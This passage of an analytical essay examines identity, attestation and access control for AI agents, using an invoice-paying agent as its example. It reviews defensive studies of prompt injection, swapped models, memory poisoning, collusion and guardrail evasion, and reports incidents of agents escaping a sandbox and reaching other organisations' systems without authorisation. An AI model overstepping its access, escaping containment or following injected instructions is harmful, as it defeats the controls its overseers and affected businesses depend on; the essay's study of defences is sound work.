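2. Trust: a member organisation must have issued a valid certificate for that key.
3. Attestation: the agent's model, its web search tool and its system prompt must match the approved versions.
4. Policy: the agent may not write to another organisation's records, process a transaction twice, or read more than one financial aid record at a time.

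A fifth layer keeps a signed log and blocks nothing. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the attack failed.

| Attack | No defence | + Identity | + Trust | + Attestation | + Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stolen or forged certificate | 53 | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Compromised partner organisation | 37 | 37 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
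| Expired certificate | 54 | 54 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Certificate from the wrong organisation | 75 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Swapped model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Replaced tool | 79 | 77 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Edited system prompt | 27 | 27 | 27 | 100 | 100 |
| Repeated transaction | 15 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 75 |
| Write to another organisation's records | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
| Bulk export by an insider | 96 | 87 | 84 | 77 | 81 |
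| Agent told to abandon its role | 44 | 61 | 68 | 69 | 67 |
| Prompt injection | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Collusion between offices | 31 | 21 | 23 | 29 | 32 |
| Average | 43 | 49 | 61 | 76 | 84 |

Attestation raised the share of these changes caught to 100%, from 0% for a swapped model, 27% for an edited system prompt and 81% for a replaced tool. The earlier layers could not catch them reliably because the agent's key and certificate stay the same. The swapped-in model was always GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did the work, so its behaviour did not reveal the swap either.

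Each of these three attacks changes a value that the check compares with an approved one, so the comparison fails regardless of the model or the wording. Repeating the attack 75 times confirms that the code works as intended, but doesn't test the check against an attacker who keeps the compared value the same. An attacker may be able to do this with tools, because ATI compares the names of a tool's module and function, and an edit inside the function leaves both names unchanged.

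The averages are less precise than they look. For the expired certificate, the certificate from the wrong organisation and the edited prompt, Nguyen and Husain tested only the version without defences and the one with the layer meant to stop the attack. They inferred the results in the other columns. Without these three attacks, the average rises from 40% to 80%.

Some results also changed when no layer should have affected them. The insider's bulk export failed in 96% of trials with no defences but in only 81% with all four layers. Nguyen and Husain treat swings of 10 to 25 points as noise. Part of the cause may be that three of the models returned some empty replies in the first two rounds, which the judges could have counted as refusals. The 19-point gain for the replaced tool is within that range, so the check's design is better evidence that it works than the trials are.

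The layers did not interfere with ordinary tasks. Agents completed 82 of 90 without the layers and 83 with them, and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

### The attacks that still succeeded

With all four layers on, 16% of attacks still succeeded, and all of these belonged to six of the 14 attack types. If each type counts equally, collusion and prompt injection make up more than half of the successful attacks.

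| Attack | Still succeeded | Share of the remainder | Gap in the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion between offices | 68% | 31% | An honest task can look the same |
| Prompt injection | 48% | 22% | No layer examines what the agent reads |
| Agent told to abandon its role | 33% | 15% | No layer addresses it |
| Write to another organisation's records | 29% | 13% | The rule covers one database tool |
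| Repeated transaction | 25% | 11% | The rule needs a transaction number |
| Bulk export by an insider | 19% | 9% | The rule covers only reads of several records |

ATI does not try to block the first three attacks. The average for the other 11 is 93%, which is a fairer measure of how well the system does what it was designed to do. The lower figure of 84% is more useful to a company deciding whether to rely on ATI, because attackers can choose attacks the system isn't designed to block.

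In the collusion attack, a single request collects private data from two offices and combines it into one profile. Some legitimate requests also need data from two offices, so a rule against this would block them too. ATI's log flags both kinds of request, and a person has to review them to tell which are attacks.

The rule against repeated transactions failed because it depends on a transaction number in the data the agent writes, and some models left the number out. The invoice agent could also leave out the invoice number, so a gate that refuses a second payment for the same invoice also has to refuse any payment without an invoice number.

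The perfect score against a compromised partner also depends on somebody having already revoked that partner, which is why ATI refuses its requests. The test therefore covers what happens after people discover the break-in. Until then, the partner's certificates are still valid.

### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated attestation layer ran in the same process as the agents and did not measure program files, container images or the host. It would miss an attacker who controls the machine, since that attacker could change the check or the values it compares.

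ATI checks a request only on entry, so if the invoice agent later called a supplier lookup agent whose prompt had been edited, nothing would measure the lookup agent. Nguyen and Husain write that a real deployment should check the receiving agent each time a request moves to another organisation.

The results above come from the simulation, not from the released software package, which uses signed reports from the agent's host. The package can detect an edited prompt only if those reports are true. Hardware attestation would reduce this dependence on the host, but some doubt would remain because researchers have published attacks that defeat the protections of several commercial trusted execution environments.

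### Zhou's attacks and the Agentic JWT prototype

Zhou tested the capability-bound certificate on a research assistant made up of a coordinator and four specialist agents, all using Claude models. The system detected all seven attacks that Zhou tried on the running agents (one passage in the paper counts six):

- an added tool
- a tool with altered code
- a different model from the one in the certificate
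- a sub-agent without a valid certificate
- delegation beyond the permitted depth
- an edited log
- output that the declared model had not written

There were no false alarms in 90 runs without an attack, so the false-alarm rate is probably below 3.3% per run.

The first six attacks break a rule that the software checks directly, so detection was expected. Detecting the seventh required replaying the model call, and Zhou made it easy to catch. The attacker's text scored 0.00 for similarity with the replayed answer, against a threshold of 0.85. The paper reports one outcome per attack, with no success rate over repeated attempts.

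Zhou compares these results with an unprotected system, OAuth, and OpenTelemetry (a standard for recording what software does). None of the three detected any of the attacks, but they aren't designed to detect a changed tool or model. Agentic JWT, which checks an agent's tools, would have been a more informative comparison.

Nine further attacks were tried only in automated unit tests, which construct a forged certificate or an altered record and confirm that the algorithm rejects it. Zhou acknowledges that these tests show the algorithm is correct, not that it would resist real attackers. None of the attacks involves editing the system prompt, which the certificate does not cover.

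Zhou's evidence on injected instructions comes from recorded attacks on a research assistant from the chip maker NVIDIA. All 2,596 security attacks in that collection succeeded against the unprotected assistant. Zhou's log can help investigators find where the harmful text entered, but the framework does not stop the agent from following it. The log is therefore a weak defence for payments, because investigators read it after the money has gone. Even so, Zhou's summary table lists no attack as undefended once all the framework's requirements hold.

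Zhou also expects replay to reveal harmful links in an agent's output. That should work if somebody altered the output after the model wrote it. But if the harmful instruction was in the input, the same model would probably produce the same harmful links, and the replay would match.

Goswami tested Agentic JWT on a group of four agents that find and repair vulnerable packages in software repositories. Goswami reproduced 12 threats, first with ordinary OAuth tokens and then with tokens that depend on the agent's checksum. Goswami claims that the prototype blocked 100% of threat requests, but does not give the number of attempts and leaves the full results to a later journal article.

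Goswami lists prompt injection among the threats and defends against it by hashing the prompt's template and restricting what may fill its blanks. But the blanks have to accept text from users and tools, and Goswami concedes that a legitimate change there is hard to distinguish from an injection and that the defence needs testing in a range of real situations. The workflow check may still prevent a misled agent from getting a token for a step outside its workflow, but not from misusing the step it is on.

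| Test | Who ran it | Attempts | Changes that a direct comparison catches | Attacks left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATI | Its designers | About 75 per attack and layer | Model, tool identity, prompt, certificates | Prompt injection, collusion, agent told to abandon its role |
| Capability-bound certificate | Zhou | One reported outcome per attack | Tools, model, delegation, log | Injected instructions; edited prompt |
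| Agentic JWT | Goswami | Not given | Prompt template, tools, configuration | Injection through the template's blanks |

In all three cases, the designers chose the attacks as well as the defences. An outside team with time and a reason to succeed might find different attacks.

### When the approved software does the wrong thing

A matching hash shows that the software is the approved version, not that it will behave well. Otsuka and colleagues define an agent's identity as the continuing relationship between what people declare it to be and what they observe it doing, and a hash covers only the declaration. The invoice agent can cause harm in several ways without any change to its approved manifest.

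A hidden instruction in an invoice doesn't change the manifest, so an agent that follows it still gets its token. The payment gate can block a payment to a new bank account. But the instruction could instead be to ignore a rival supplier's invoices, and the gate wouldn't catch this because it only checks requested payments.

ATI's figures for prompt injection fit this account. The attack failed in 51% of trials without any defence and in 52% with all four layers. The choice of model made far more difference. The attack failed in 93% of trials on one model and in none on two others. A company that picks its model based on such a test would still need to repeat it with each new version of the model and with new wordings of the attack.

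Poisoned memory makes the harm last longer. On Monday an invoice might lead the agent to store a false memory that Supplier 114 has confirmed a new account. The invoice looks harmless by itself, and the agent makes no payment. On Thursday a genuine invoice arrives from Supplier 114, and the agent uses the false account number. The agent has by then renewed its token hundreds of times and passed every measurement, because the manifest doesn't cover ordinary memories. Restarting the agent or replacing release 7 with release 8 doesn't help if the agent loads the same memory again. The company has to find the false entry or restore a copy of the memory from before Monday, so each entry should record which document it came from.

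An agent may also write its own code after the company has approved the manifest. If the invoice agent writes short scripts to read unusual file formats, the manifest can cover the tool that runs them but not the scripts.

Zhou argues that full verification of such an agent must be expensive, because rerunning the code is the only method that works for every program. At most half of the computing budget then goes to useful tasks. With *k* independent verifiers the useful share falls further:

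$$\text{useful share} \le \frac{1}{k+1}$$

A verifier that checks less leaves some runs unexamined. It can't always rely on inspecting the program instead, because Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its output is safe.

Zhou calls this argument informal. It matters less for the invoice agent than it first appears. The theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but the company can restrict what its agent's scripts can do. A script that reads an invoice only has to return a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. It can run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the network, credentials or the agent's memory. A fixed program can then check the three values before the agent uses them. The script might still get the amount wrong, but it cannot send a payment or read the agent's key.

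Finally, the approved version may have been faulty from the start. Suppose release 8 mistakes credit notes, which reduce what the company owes, for invoices. The reviewers tested it on past invoices, none of which was a credit note. Every copy of release 8 has the approved hash and makes the same mistake. If an employee corrects the prompt on one server without approval, the issuer refuses to give the corrected copy credentials. In ATI's test, the hash check likewise rejected a substitute model that was working properly.

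Testing before approval reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. As with replay checks, if the agent processes 300 randomly chosen past invoices without a mistake, its error rate on similar invoices is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That still allows up to three wrong payments a month. The calculation doesn't apply to invoices that an attacker writes to trigger a mistake, or to a new kind of document. A model with a hidden trigger could pass the same tests, and later replays would not reveal it, because they would compare the model with itself.

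### Proving that a safety check ran

Many agents have a guardrail, a program that examines their inputs, answers or tool calls and blocks those it judges unsafe. A customer who uses an agent on another company's servers can't see whether the guardrail is switched on. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use attestation to show that it is:

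1. The developer publishes the code of the guardrail and of a wrapper program that passes all the agent's inputs and outputs through it.
2. The wrapper and guardrail start in a trusted execution environment, which measures them.
3. The wrapper then loads the developer's agent, which stays private and unmeasured.
4. For each request, the hardware signs a report that contains the measurement and a hash of the request and the response.
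5. The customer compares the measurement with the published code, and the hash with the messages sent and received.

A proof that identifies the safety check but not the agent is almost the reverse of a manifest hash. It would suit a vendor who rents out an invoice agent and wants to keep the prompt secret. The vendor could change the prompt or the model every day without affecting the proof.

Jin and colleagues tested their implementation on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Verification correctly failed in all 10 trials with altered guardrail code, all 100 with an altered report and all 100 with an altered response. The guardrails and the agent's replies took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and each report added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for the smallest otherwise suitable server.

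The guardrails were much less reliable than the proof. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, found 54% of the unsafe content in a test set, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. A customer could therefore receive valid proofs with the 46% it missed. Loki, a program that checks facts through web searches, found 81% of false statements. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

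Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can practise against a private copy until harmful answers get through. The unmeasured agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by accepting only prompts, and no executable code, from the developer.

In their experiments, Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the measured code in the enclave only sent it a request and used the answer. The attestation report proves that this code made the call as published, but the customer has to trust the service to run the right model.

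Fixed payment rules would avoid several of these problems. A vendor could prove that its wrapper compares each account number with the customer's supplier list, and the comparison needs no outside model. The proof would support a narrow claim that the customer can understand, such as "this program refused every account that was not on the list".

### Attesting what an agent does

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, try to extend attestation from software to behaviour. They focus on agents on supercomputers, where many research groups share storage and machines. An agent there may have valid credentials and approved software but still follow instructions that another user has planted in a file. Li and colleagues call this a hijacked authorized agent. Their system, AEGIS, compares the agent's actions with limits set for the task.

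Each agent starts with a signed profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use, how much data it may send, and whether it may share data with other agents. The user can write the profile, choose a template, or let a language model derive the profile from the task description. A monitor on each machine records the agent's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, start a program or use the network. The monitor sends signed evidence to a central verifier at regular intervals. For a minor violation, the verifier can have the agent slowed down. For a serious one, it can have the agent suspended or stopped and its credentials revoked.

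The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards, the verifier raises an alert about a possible hidden channel. In ATI's collusion attack, by contrast, a single request openly collects data from two offices. In both cases, each step may look harmless by itself.

For the invoice agent, this kind of monitoring would cover actions that never reach a gate, such as opening a file of passwords on its own server or connecting to an unknown address. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their agents reached other organisations' systems without a valid grant. An agent may find a way around the gate, so the company also needs to monitor and restrict the machine the agent runs on.

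Li and colleagues report that AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack they built, with a median delay of less than a second when the monitors reported every second. They observed no false alarms on the ordinary work they tested. The limits in the profile alone detected 75% of attacks, and AEGIS needed a list of known injection patterns to detect the rest. That weakens the case for the design, because Li and colleagues criticise such lists elsewhere in the paper, arguing that attackers can disguise the patterns.

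A one-second delay is short enough to interrupt a large data theft, but a bank may accept a payment in less than a second. The payment gate must therefore still approve or block each payment before the money moves. The profile also cannot reveal harm in an action it allows. If the invoice agent paid a listed supplier for goods that never arrived, AEGIS would report that the agent had complied.

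## Who answers for an agent that is treated as software

If the approved invoice agent pays for goods that never arrived and the supplier disappears, the company can suspend the agent but can't recover the money from it, because the agent owns nothing. A human or organisation has to bear the loss. Access control can record who that is without treating the agent as a person, although a record doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay.

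### What a gate needs to know

The case for leaving personhood out of access control has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To decide on a request, a gate needs to know which software is asking, which human or organisation stands behind it, and what that combination may do.
2. The gate can find this out by comparing a hash, checking a signature against a register, and looking up a rule.
3. None of these steps depends on whether the software has intentions, rights or duties.
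4. A gate can therefore limit an agent's access before anyone settles whether it is an agent in the philosophical sense or a person in law.

The argument requires a party behind the software that a court can hold to account, but that party need not be the agent. This doesn't imply that AI systems have no minds, or that the law should never recognise them.

Security engineers and lawyers use words such as "principal" differently, which makes it harder to see who answers for an agent. In an AWS key policy, the "Principal" is whoever may use the key, which can be a program's role. In the law of agency, which determines when one person's acts bind another, the principal would be the company the program acts for.

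| Word | In access control | In agency law |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Any party to an access decision, such as a user, machine or program | The person for whom the agent acts |
| Agent | Here, software that chooses actions and carries them out | A person who agrees to act for the principal |
| Identity | The names, keys and attributes by which a system recognises a party | Which human or organisation someone is |
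| Authority | What the gate's rules allow | What the principal has allowed, or appears to have allowed |

The two kinds of authority do not always match. If the invoice agent agrees by email to buy 1,000 units, it might not send a request to any gate, but the company may still owe the supplier for the order.

### Binding the agent to someone

Lin and colleagues designed BAID around a choice between two models of responsibility. Either the agent bears liability itself, which implies that it is a legal person, or it is a tool bound to a particular human or organisation. They call the tool model the only practicable one, because AI systems have no legal status and agency law attributes an agent's acts to its principal. The point about legal status holds only as long as the law stays as it is. The argument from agency law is weaker, because that law was written for agents who can consent. A simpler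 reason to treat the agent as a tool is that people are generally responsible for what they do with their tools.

BAID records the link between a user and their agents on a blockchain. An approved institution confirms who the user is, and the user can prove to others that it has done so without revealing personal data. The user then registers each agent under their own blockchain entry, where a merchant can look it up. The registration is better evidence of who owns an agent than of who ordered a particular purchase, because an attacker who controls the machine can defeat BAID's face check.

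Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use the term identity binding for the general process of authenticating somebody's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a licence plate, which can be traced to a car's owner through a register. The party bound to an agent need not be fully responsible for everything it does. An employee, the manager who reviews the agent's work and the company may share responsibility, and an insurer could also accept part of it.

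An agent can be linked to an identity without making that identity public. A supplier needs to know which company the invoice agent pays for, but not which clerk set it up. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it when legal action requires it, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. They also warn that less anonymity could deter whistleblowers and expose people to harassment, so some uses of agents should not require binding.

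### Signed records of delegation

Binding alone does not show what the responsible party allowed. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, to record this. Their design uses three tokens:

- **A user token** identifies the clerk, as in an ordinary login.
- **An agent token** identifies the invoice agent and can describe its capabilities and limits.
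- **A delegation token** states what the agent may do and until when. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, and the clerk signs it.

The payment system checks all three. South and colleagues specify the contents of the agent token only loosely, so the company could include the manifest hash. The clerk's signature would then cover only one version of the software, so the company would need a new agent token and a new delegation after Tuesday's edit to the prompt. The design reduces privacy, because the login provider can see which services each agent visits.

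When agents pass work to other agents, the record has to cover each step. *AIP* does this with a chain of ever narrower permissions. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, proposes a chain that only keeps a record. The Human Delegation Provenance protocol starts with a signed statement of who authorised a task, for what purpose and within what limits. Each delegation adds a "hop" with the agent's name, the time and a summary of the action. For hop *n*, the signature is:

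$$\sigma_n = \text{Sign}\big(\text{canonical}([\sigma_0,\ hop_1,\ \dots,\ hop_{n-1},\ new_n])\big)$$

Here σ<sub>0</sub> is the signature on the original authorisation, each earlier hop includes its own signature, and *new*<sub>*n*</sub> is the new hop before signing. If somebody changes the first hop, its signature and every later one fail. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session's identifier can check a chain of ten hops offline, which Dalugoda estimates takes under 2 milliseconds.

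The record has several gaps:

- **It does not enforce anything.** If the clerk authorises only lookups, HDP does not stop a payment. The gate has to compare the request with the record.
- **It does not prove which agent acted.** In the first version, every signature uses the issuer's key. Dalugoda acknowledges that a signature shows only that the issuer recorded the step. If the agents hold that key themselves, any of them could also forge the clerk's authorisation.
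- **Someone can cut off the end.** Dalugoda writes that removing a hop makes verification fail. That is true in the middle of the chain, but if an agent deletes the last hop, the shorter chain is still valid. Each agent should therefore keep a copy of what it passed on.
- **The summary may be false.** A misled agent can add a genuine hop with a wrong description of what it is doing.

Dalugoda works for Helixar, the company that publishes the HDP software, and describes no tests against attackers. The need for some record of this kind is easier to show. Dalugoda cites the *2025 AI Agent Index*, which found that only one of 30 agent products signed its requests cryptographically.

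### Whose act it is in current law

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship between persons who both consent to it. Its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, likewise argue that AI agents are software and that applying agency law to them directly is a mistake. The threat of being fired or sued can deter an employee from exceeding their authority, but it doesn't deter a program. Desai and Riedl would instead use agency law as a list of harms to prevent, many of them through limits in APIs.

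Such limits don't account for the purpose of a payment, as an example from Desai and Riedl shows. A manager tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier although another costs $75. The assistant probably had the authority to choose it, because a reasonable person could understand the instruction that way. A gate with a $100 limit would refuse the payment, while one with a $200 limit would also allow the same payment to deliver a birthday card. Desai and Riedl therefore also want developers to train agents in the duty of loyalty, which requires a human agent to put the principal's interests first.

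Courts can often hold a company responsible without deciding what its software is. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada after its website's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discounted fare. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him, but the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found the company negligent. South and colleagues note that it is still uncertain how doctrines such as apparent authority will adapt to AI agents. Under that doctrine, a company can be bound by an act that a third party reasonably believed it had authorised. A delegation that the third party can verify leaves less room for disputes over what the company authorised.

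The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, recognises contracts that programs make without a human reviewing them. It also covers some errors. Suppose the company and a supplier agree that the supplier will check each order against a signed delegation. If the agent mistakenly orders 1,000 units when the delegation allows ten, and the supplier skips the check, the company may be able to avoid the order.

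Criminal law is harder to apply because it usually requires a guilty state of mind. The law firm Alston & Bird considers this problem under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes three situations:

| What the user did | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to break in | The agent is the user's tool, and the user's intent counts |
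| Gave a vague instruction to an agent with known hacking abilities | Depends on how foreseeable the break-in was, and whether the user deliberately avoided finding out |
| Gave a legitimate task, and the agent broke in unexpectedly | Intent is hard to prove, unless the operator ignored warnings or disabled safety controls |

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, resembles the last row. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models escaped an isolated environment and broke into the platform without step-by-step human direction. When the law firm published its analysis on 30 July, no court had ruled on criminal liability for hacking by an autonomous agent.

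Civil liability is easier to establish. According to Alston & Bird, California generally bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability solely on the grounds that the system acted autonomously. The firm recommends keeping records of prompts, permissions and approvals. A log of manifest hashes could be useful evidence for either side, since it might show that an outsider had altered the invoice agent or that the company had approved the faulty version after a warning.

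### National identities for agents

Estonia and China both plan official identities for agents. The Government of Estonia announced in June that the prime minister, Kristen Michal, had backed a proposal for "AI ID codes" (*Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, 2026). A code could, for example, permit an agent to view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment, or act within a financial limit (ERR News, *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, 2026).

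Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, writes in *Built for Delegation* (2026) that the plan extends a system in which Estonians already delegate powers to one another. He rejects the reading in some headlines that it gives legal rights to bots. An accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, with rights the company has granted her. An agent doing the same work today has to use its owner's identity, so the tax office cannot tell the agent from its owner.

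In Ilves's account, which is not government policy, a person requests a second code for use by machines. It has the same format as the personal code but probably starts with a 9, and a separate register links it to its owner. The code covers all of the owner's software, not one agent, so it stays the same however often the owner replaces that software. This makes it almost the opposite of a manifest hash, which changes when the agent is edited. A tax office that wanted to know both who was responsible and which software was running would have to check the code and the hash.

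The code would make it easier to find the responsible party, but not to decide what that party owes. The Croatian technology magazine Bug points out in *Estonija prva u svijetu uvodi digitalni ID za AI agente* that Michal gave no starting date and did not explain how liability would work when an agent with its own code makes a mistake.

China has moved faster on issuing codes. In June, its State Administration for Market Regulation released a national standard for connecting agents, according to News' *China designing identity management system for AI agents* (2026). The standard's seven parts include identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what an agent can do, and tool use. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that officials issued more than 2,000 codes at a conference in Beijing, and describes each as unique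 and traceable.

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for further standards on agent identifiers. It does not yet prescribe how to authenticate an agent or establish its authority to act for a user, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*. Without authentication and established authority, an identifier is only a name that another program could copy.

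### Objections to leaving personhood aside

Every running copy of a software version has the same hash. If one of a thousand copies of release 8 pays false invoices because of something in its memory, the hash can't identify which one. Chan and colleagues propose identifiers for agent instances, comparable to the numbers an operating system gives to running programs. If each copy has its own key, investigators can also use the payment log to trace the payments to one copy, and the company can revoke only that copy's key. This answers the objection that a hash can't single out the faulty copy, as long as copies never share keys and the company preserves that copy's memory for investigators.

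Revocation also compensates nobody, and access control has no full answer to that. It can, however, limit the amount at stake. If an agent can pay out at most *L* a day and the company expects to detect a theft within *d* days, the responsible party needs insurance or a deposit *C* such that:

$$C \ge L \times d$$

The American subsidiary's agent has a $2,000 daily limit, so the formula gives a maximum loss of $60,000 if detection takes up to 30 days. The formula covers only money that passes through the gate. It does not limit the harm from a leaked customer list or a false accusation that the agent emails to a client.

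Someone also has to decide who was at fault. The American Arbitration Association and a group of companies have introduced the Legal Context Protocol, which lets agents find and verify the terms of a deal, the law that governs it and the procedure for disputes. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that the protocol is meant to complement systems that record payments and identities. A customer who wins a dispute can still collect compensation only if the defendant is able to pay.

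The party responsible for an agent may have no money or may no longer be around. A fraudster can register an agent to a shell company, empty the company's account and let it go bankrupt. An operator may die or disappear while the agent keeps running, perhaps paying for its own server from a cryptocurrency wallet. A signature from a registered company is still valid in all these cases. A bank can respond by asking for more than a name, such as a deposit, proof of insurance or a guarantee from a parent company. It can also refuse an agent if the responsible party stops renewing its registration. These measures protect the bank, but they don't protect a stranger who deals with the agent by email without checking anything.

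The last objection is that predicting what an agent will try may require describing it as if it had goals. In Desai and Riedl's example, a list of legal moves is enough to predict the behaviour of a chess program that can only move pieces. If the program can act beyond the board, it might distract its opponent or seize extra computing power, and the easiest way to foresee this is to ask what would help it win. The Hugging Face intrusion is a reason to take this approach seriously.

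The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance, and argued that people can usefully adopt it even towards a chess computer. The people who write a gate's rules may need it to work out which routes to block, but comparing an account number with a list, as the gate does, does not require it. The third premise is therefore true of the gate's decision, but too strong as a claim about security work in general. Describing an agent's goals still doesn't give it rights or settle whether it has experiences.

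### The case for legal status

Some scholars want the law to give certain AI systems a status of their own. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. The proposal concerns future systems that match humans and pursue their own goals, not invoice agents. If humans can shut down such a system at will and the law gives it no way to protect its interests, they argue, each side has a reason to disable the other first. With these rights, both sides could gain more from continued trade than from conflict. The argument is based on human safety and does not require the systems to be conscious.

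In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated robots should become "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. If such a robot had money or insurance, a victim might not have to prove whether the developer, the vendor or the user made the mistake. Supporters of legal status can also point out that companies have rights and duties even though they have no minds.

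Unlike an agent, a company acts through directors whom a court can punish. If an agent had legal status and no assets, its owner could use it to avoid liability. Legislators could require the agent to hold capital or insurance, but they can require the same of the owner, as they do with car owners. In 2020 the European Parliament took the view that AI systems have no legal personality.

That reply addresses compensation but not Salib and Goldstein's concern about conflict. Their argument depends on whether systems with lasting goals of their own will emerge and whether they would keep their bargains, neither of which access control can settle. It also doesn't refute the four steps above. If the law recognised such a system, a gate would still check its software and permissions, but the listed responsible party would be the system itself. A rule that locked the system out after every change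 to its own software would need a stronger justification, because the rule would restrict a party with rights.

### Who approves the software

Whoever maintains the approved list decides which software may act. Richard Stallman objected to this power in trusted computing. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted much of the hardware but wanted to change attestation. In *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003), he proposed an "owner override", which would let a computer's owner choose what the machine reports about its software. The owner could still use measurements of the software to find a virus, but a website could no longer use them to require a particular browser.

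When the proposal is applied to agents, the effect of an override depends on who relies on the check. If the company owns the agent, the database and the gate, an override does no harm as long as attackers cannot use it. If a bank relies on the report, an override makes the report worthless, because the company could run any software and report the approved hash. The bank can instead let the company choose the software and bear the losses. The company then maintains its own approved list, and the bank relies on payment limits and a solvent responsible party.

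A strict list of approved hashes is hardest on people who write or modify their own agents. If a small firm adds a careful rule about new bank accounts to an open-source invoice agent, the modified agent has a hash that no vendor has published. If banks accept only the hashes of a few large vendors, the firm has to remove its rule or pay its bills by hand. An agent that rewrites its own instructions has a new hash after each change. Its operator could seek approval for a fixed outer program and treat whatever the agent writes as untrusted, with narrow limits on what it can do.

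The list's owner may also have commercial reasons to refuse. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon objected to an AI browser that shopped in customers' accounts with the customers' permission. A court found Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims because Amazon had expressly withdrawn its own authorisation. Alston & Bird reports that the court's injunction is on hold during the appeal. If the reasoning stands, a user's consent may not be enough to let an agent into the user's own account, and a shop could exclude a competitor's agent as easily as a dangerous one.

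An independent certifier may also approve agents without checking them properly. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often carried out no checks. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than sites without the seal, probably because sites with the most to hide had the most to gain from it. Chan and colleagues suggest oversight of certifiers and more openness about how they work. A bank that approves agents could publish its tests, accept any version that passes them, regardless of who wrote it, and explain any refusal. The small firm would still need another round of testing after each prompt edit, so for small payments a low limit and a deposit may suit both the firm and the bank better.
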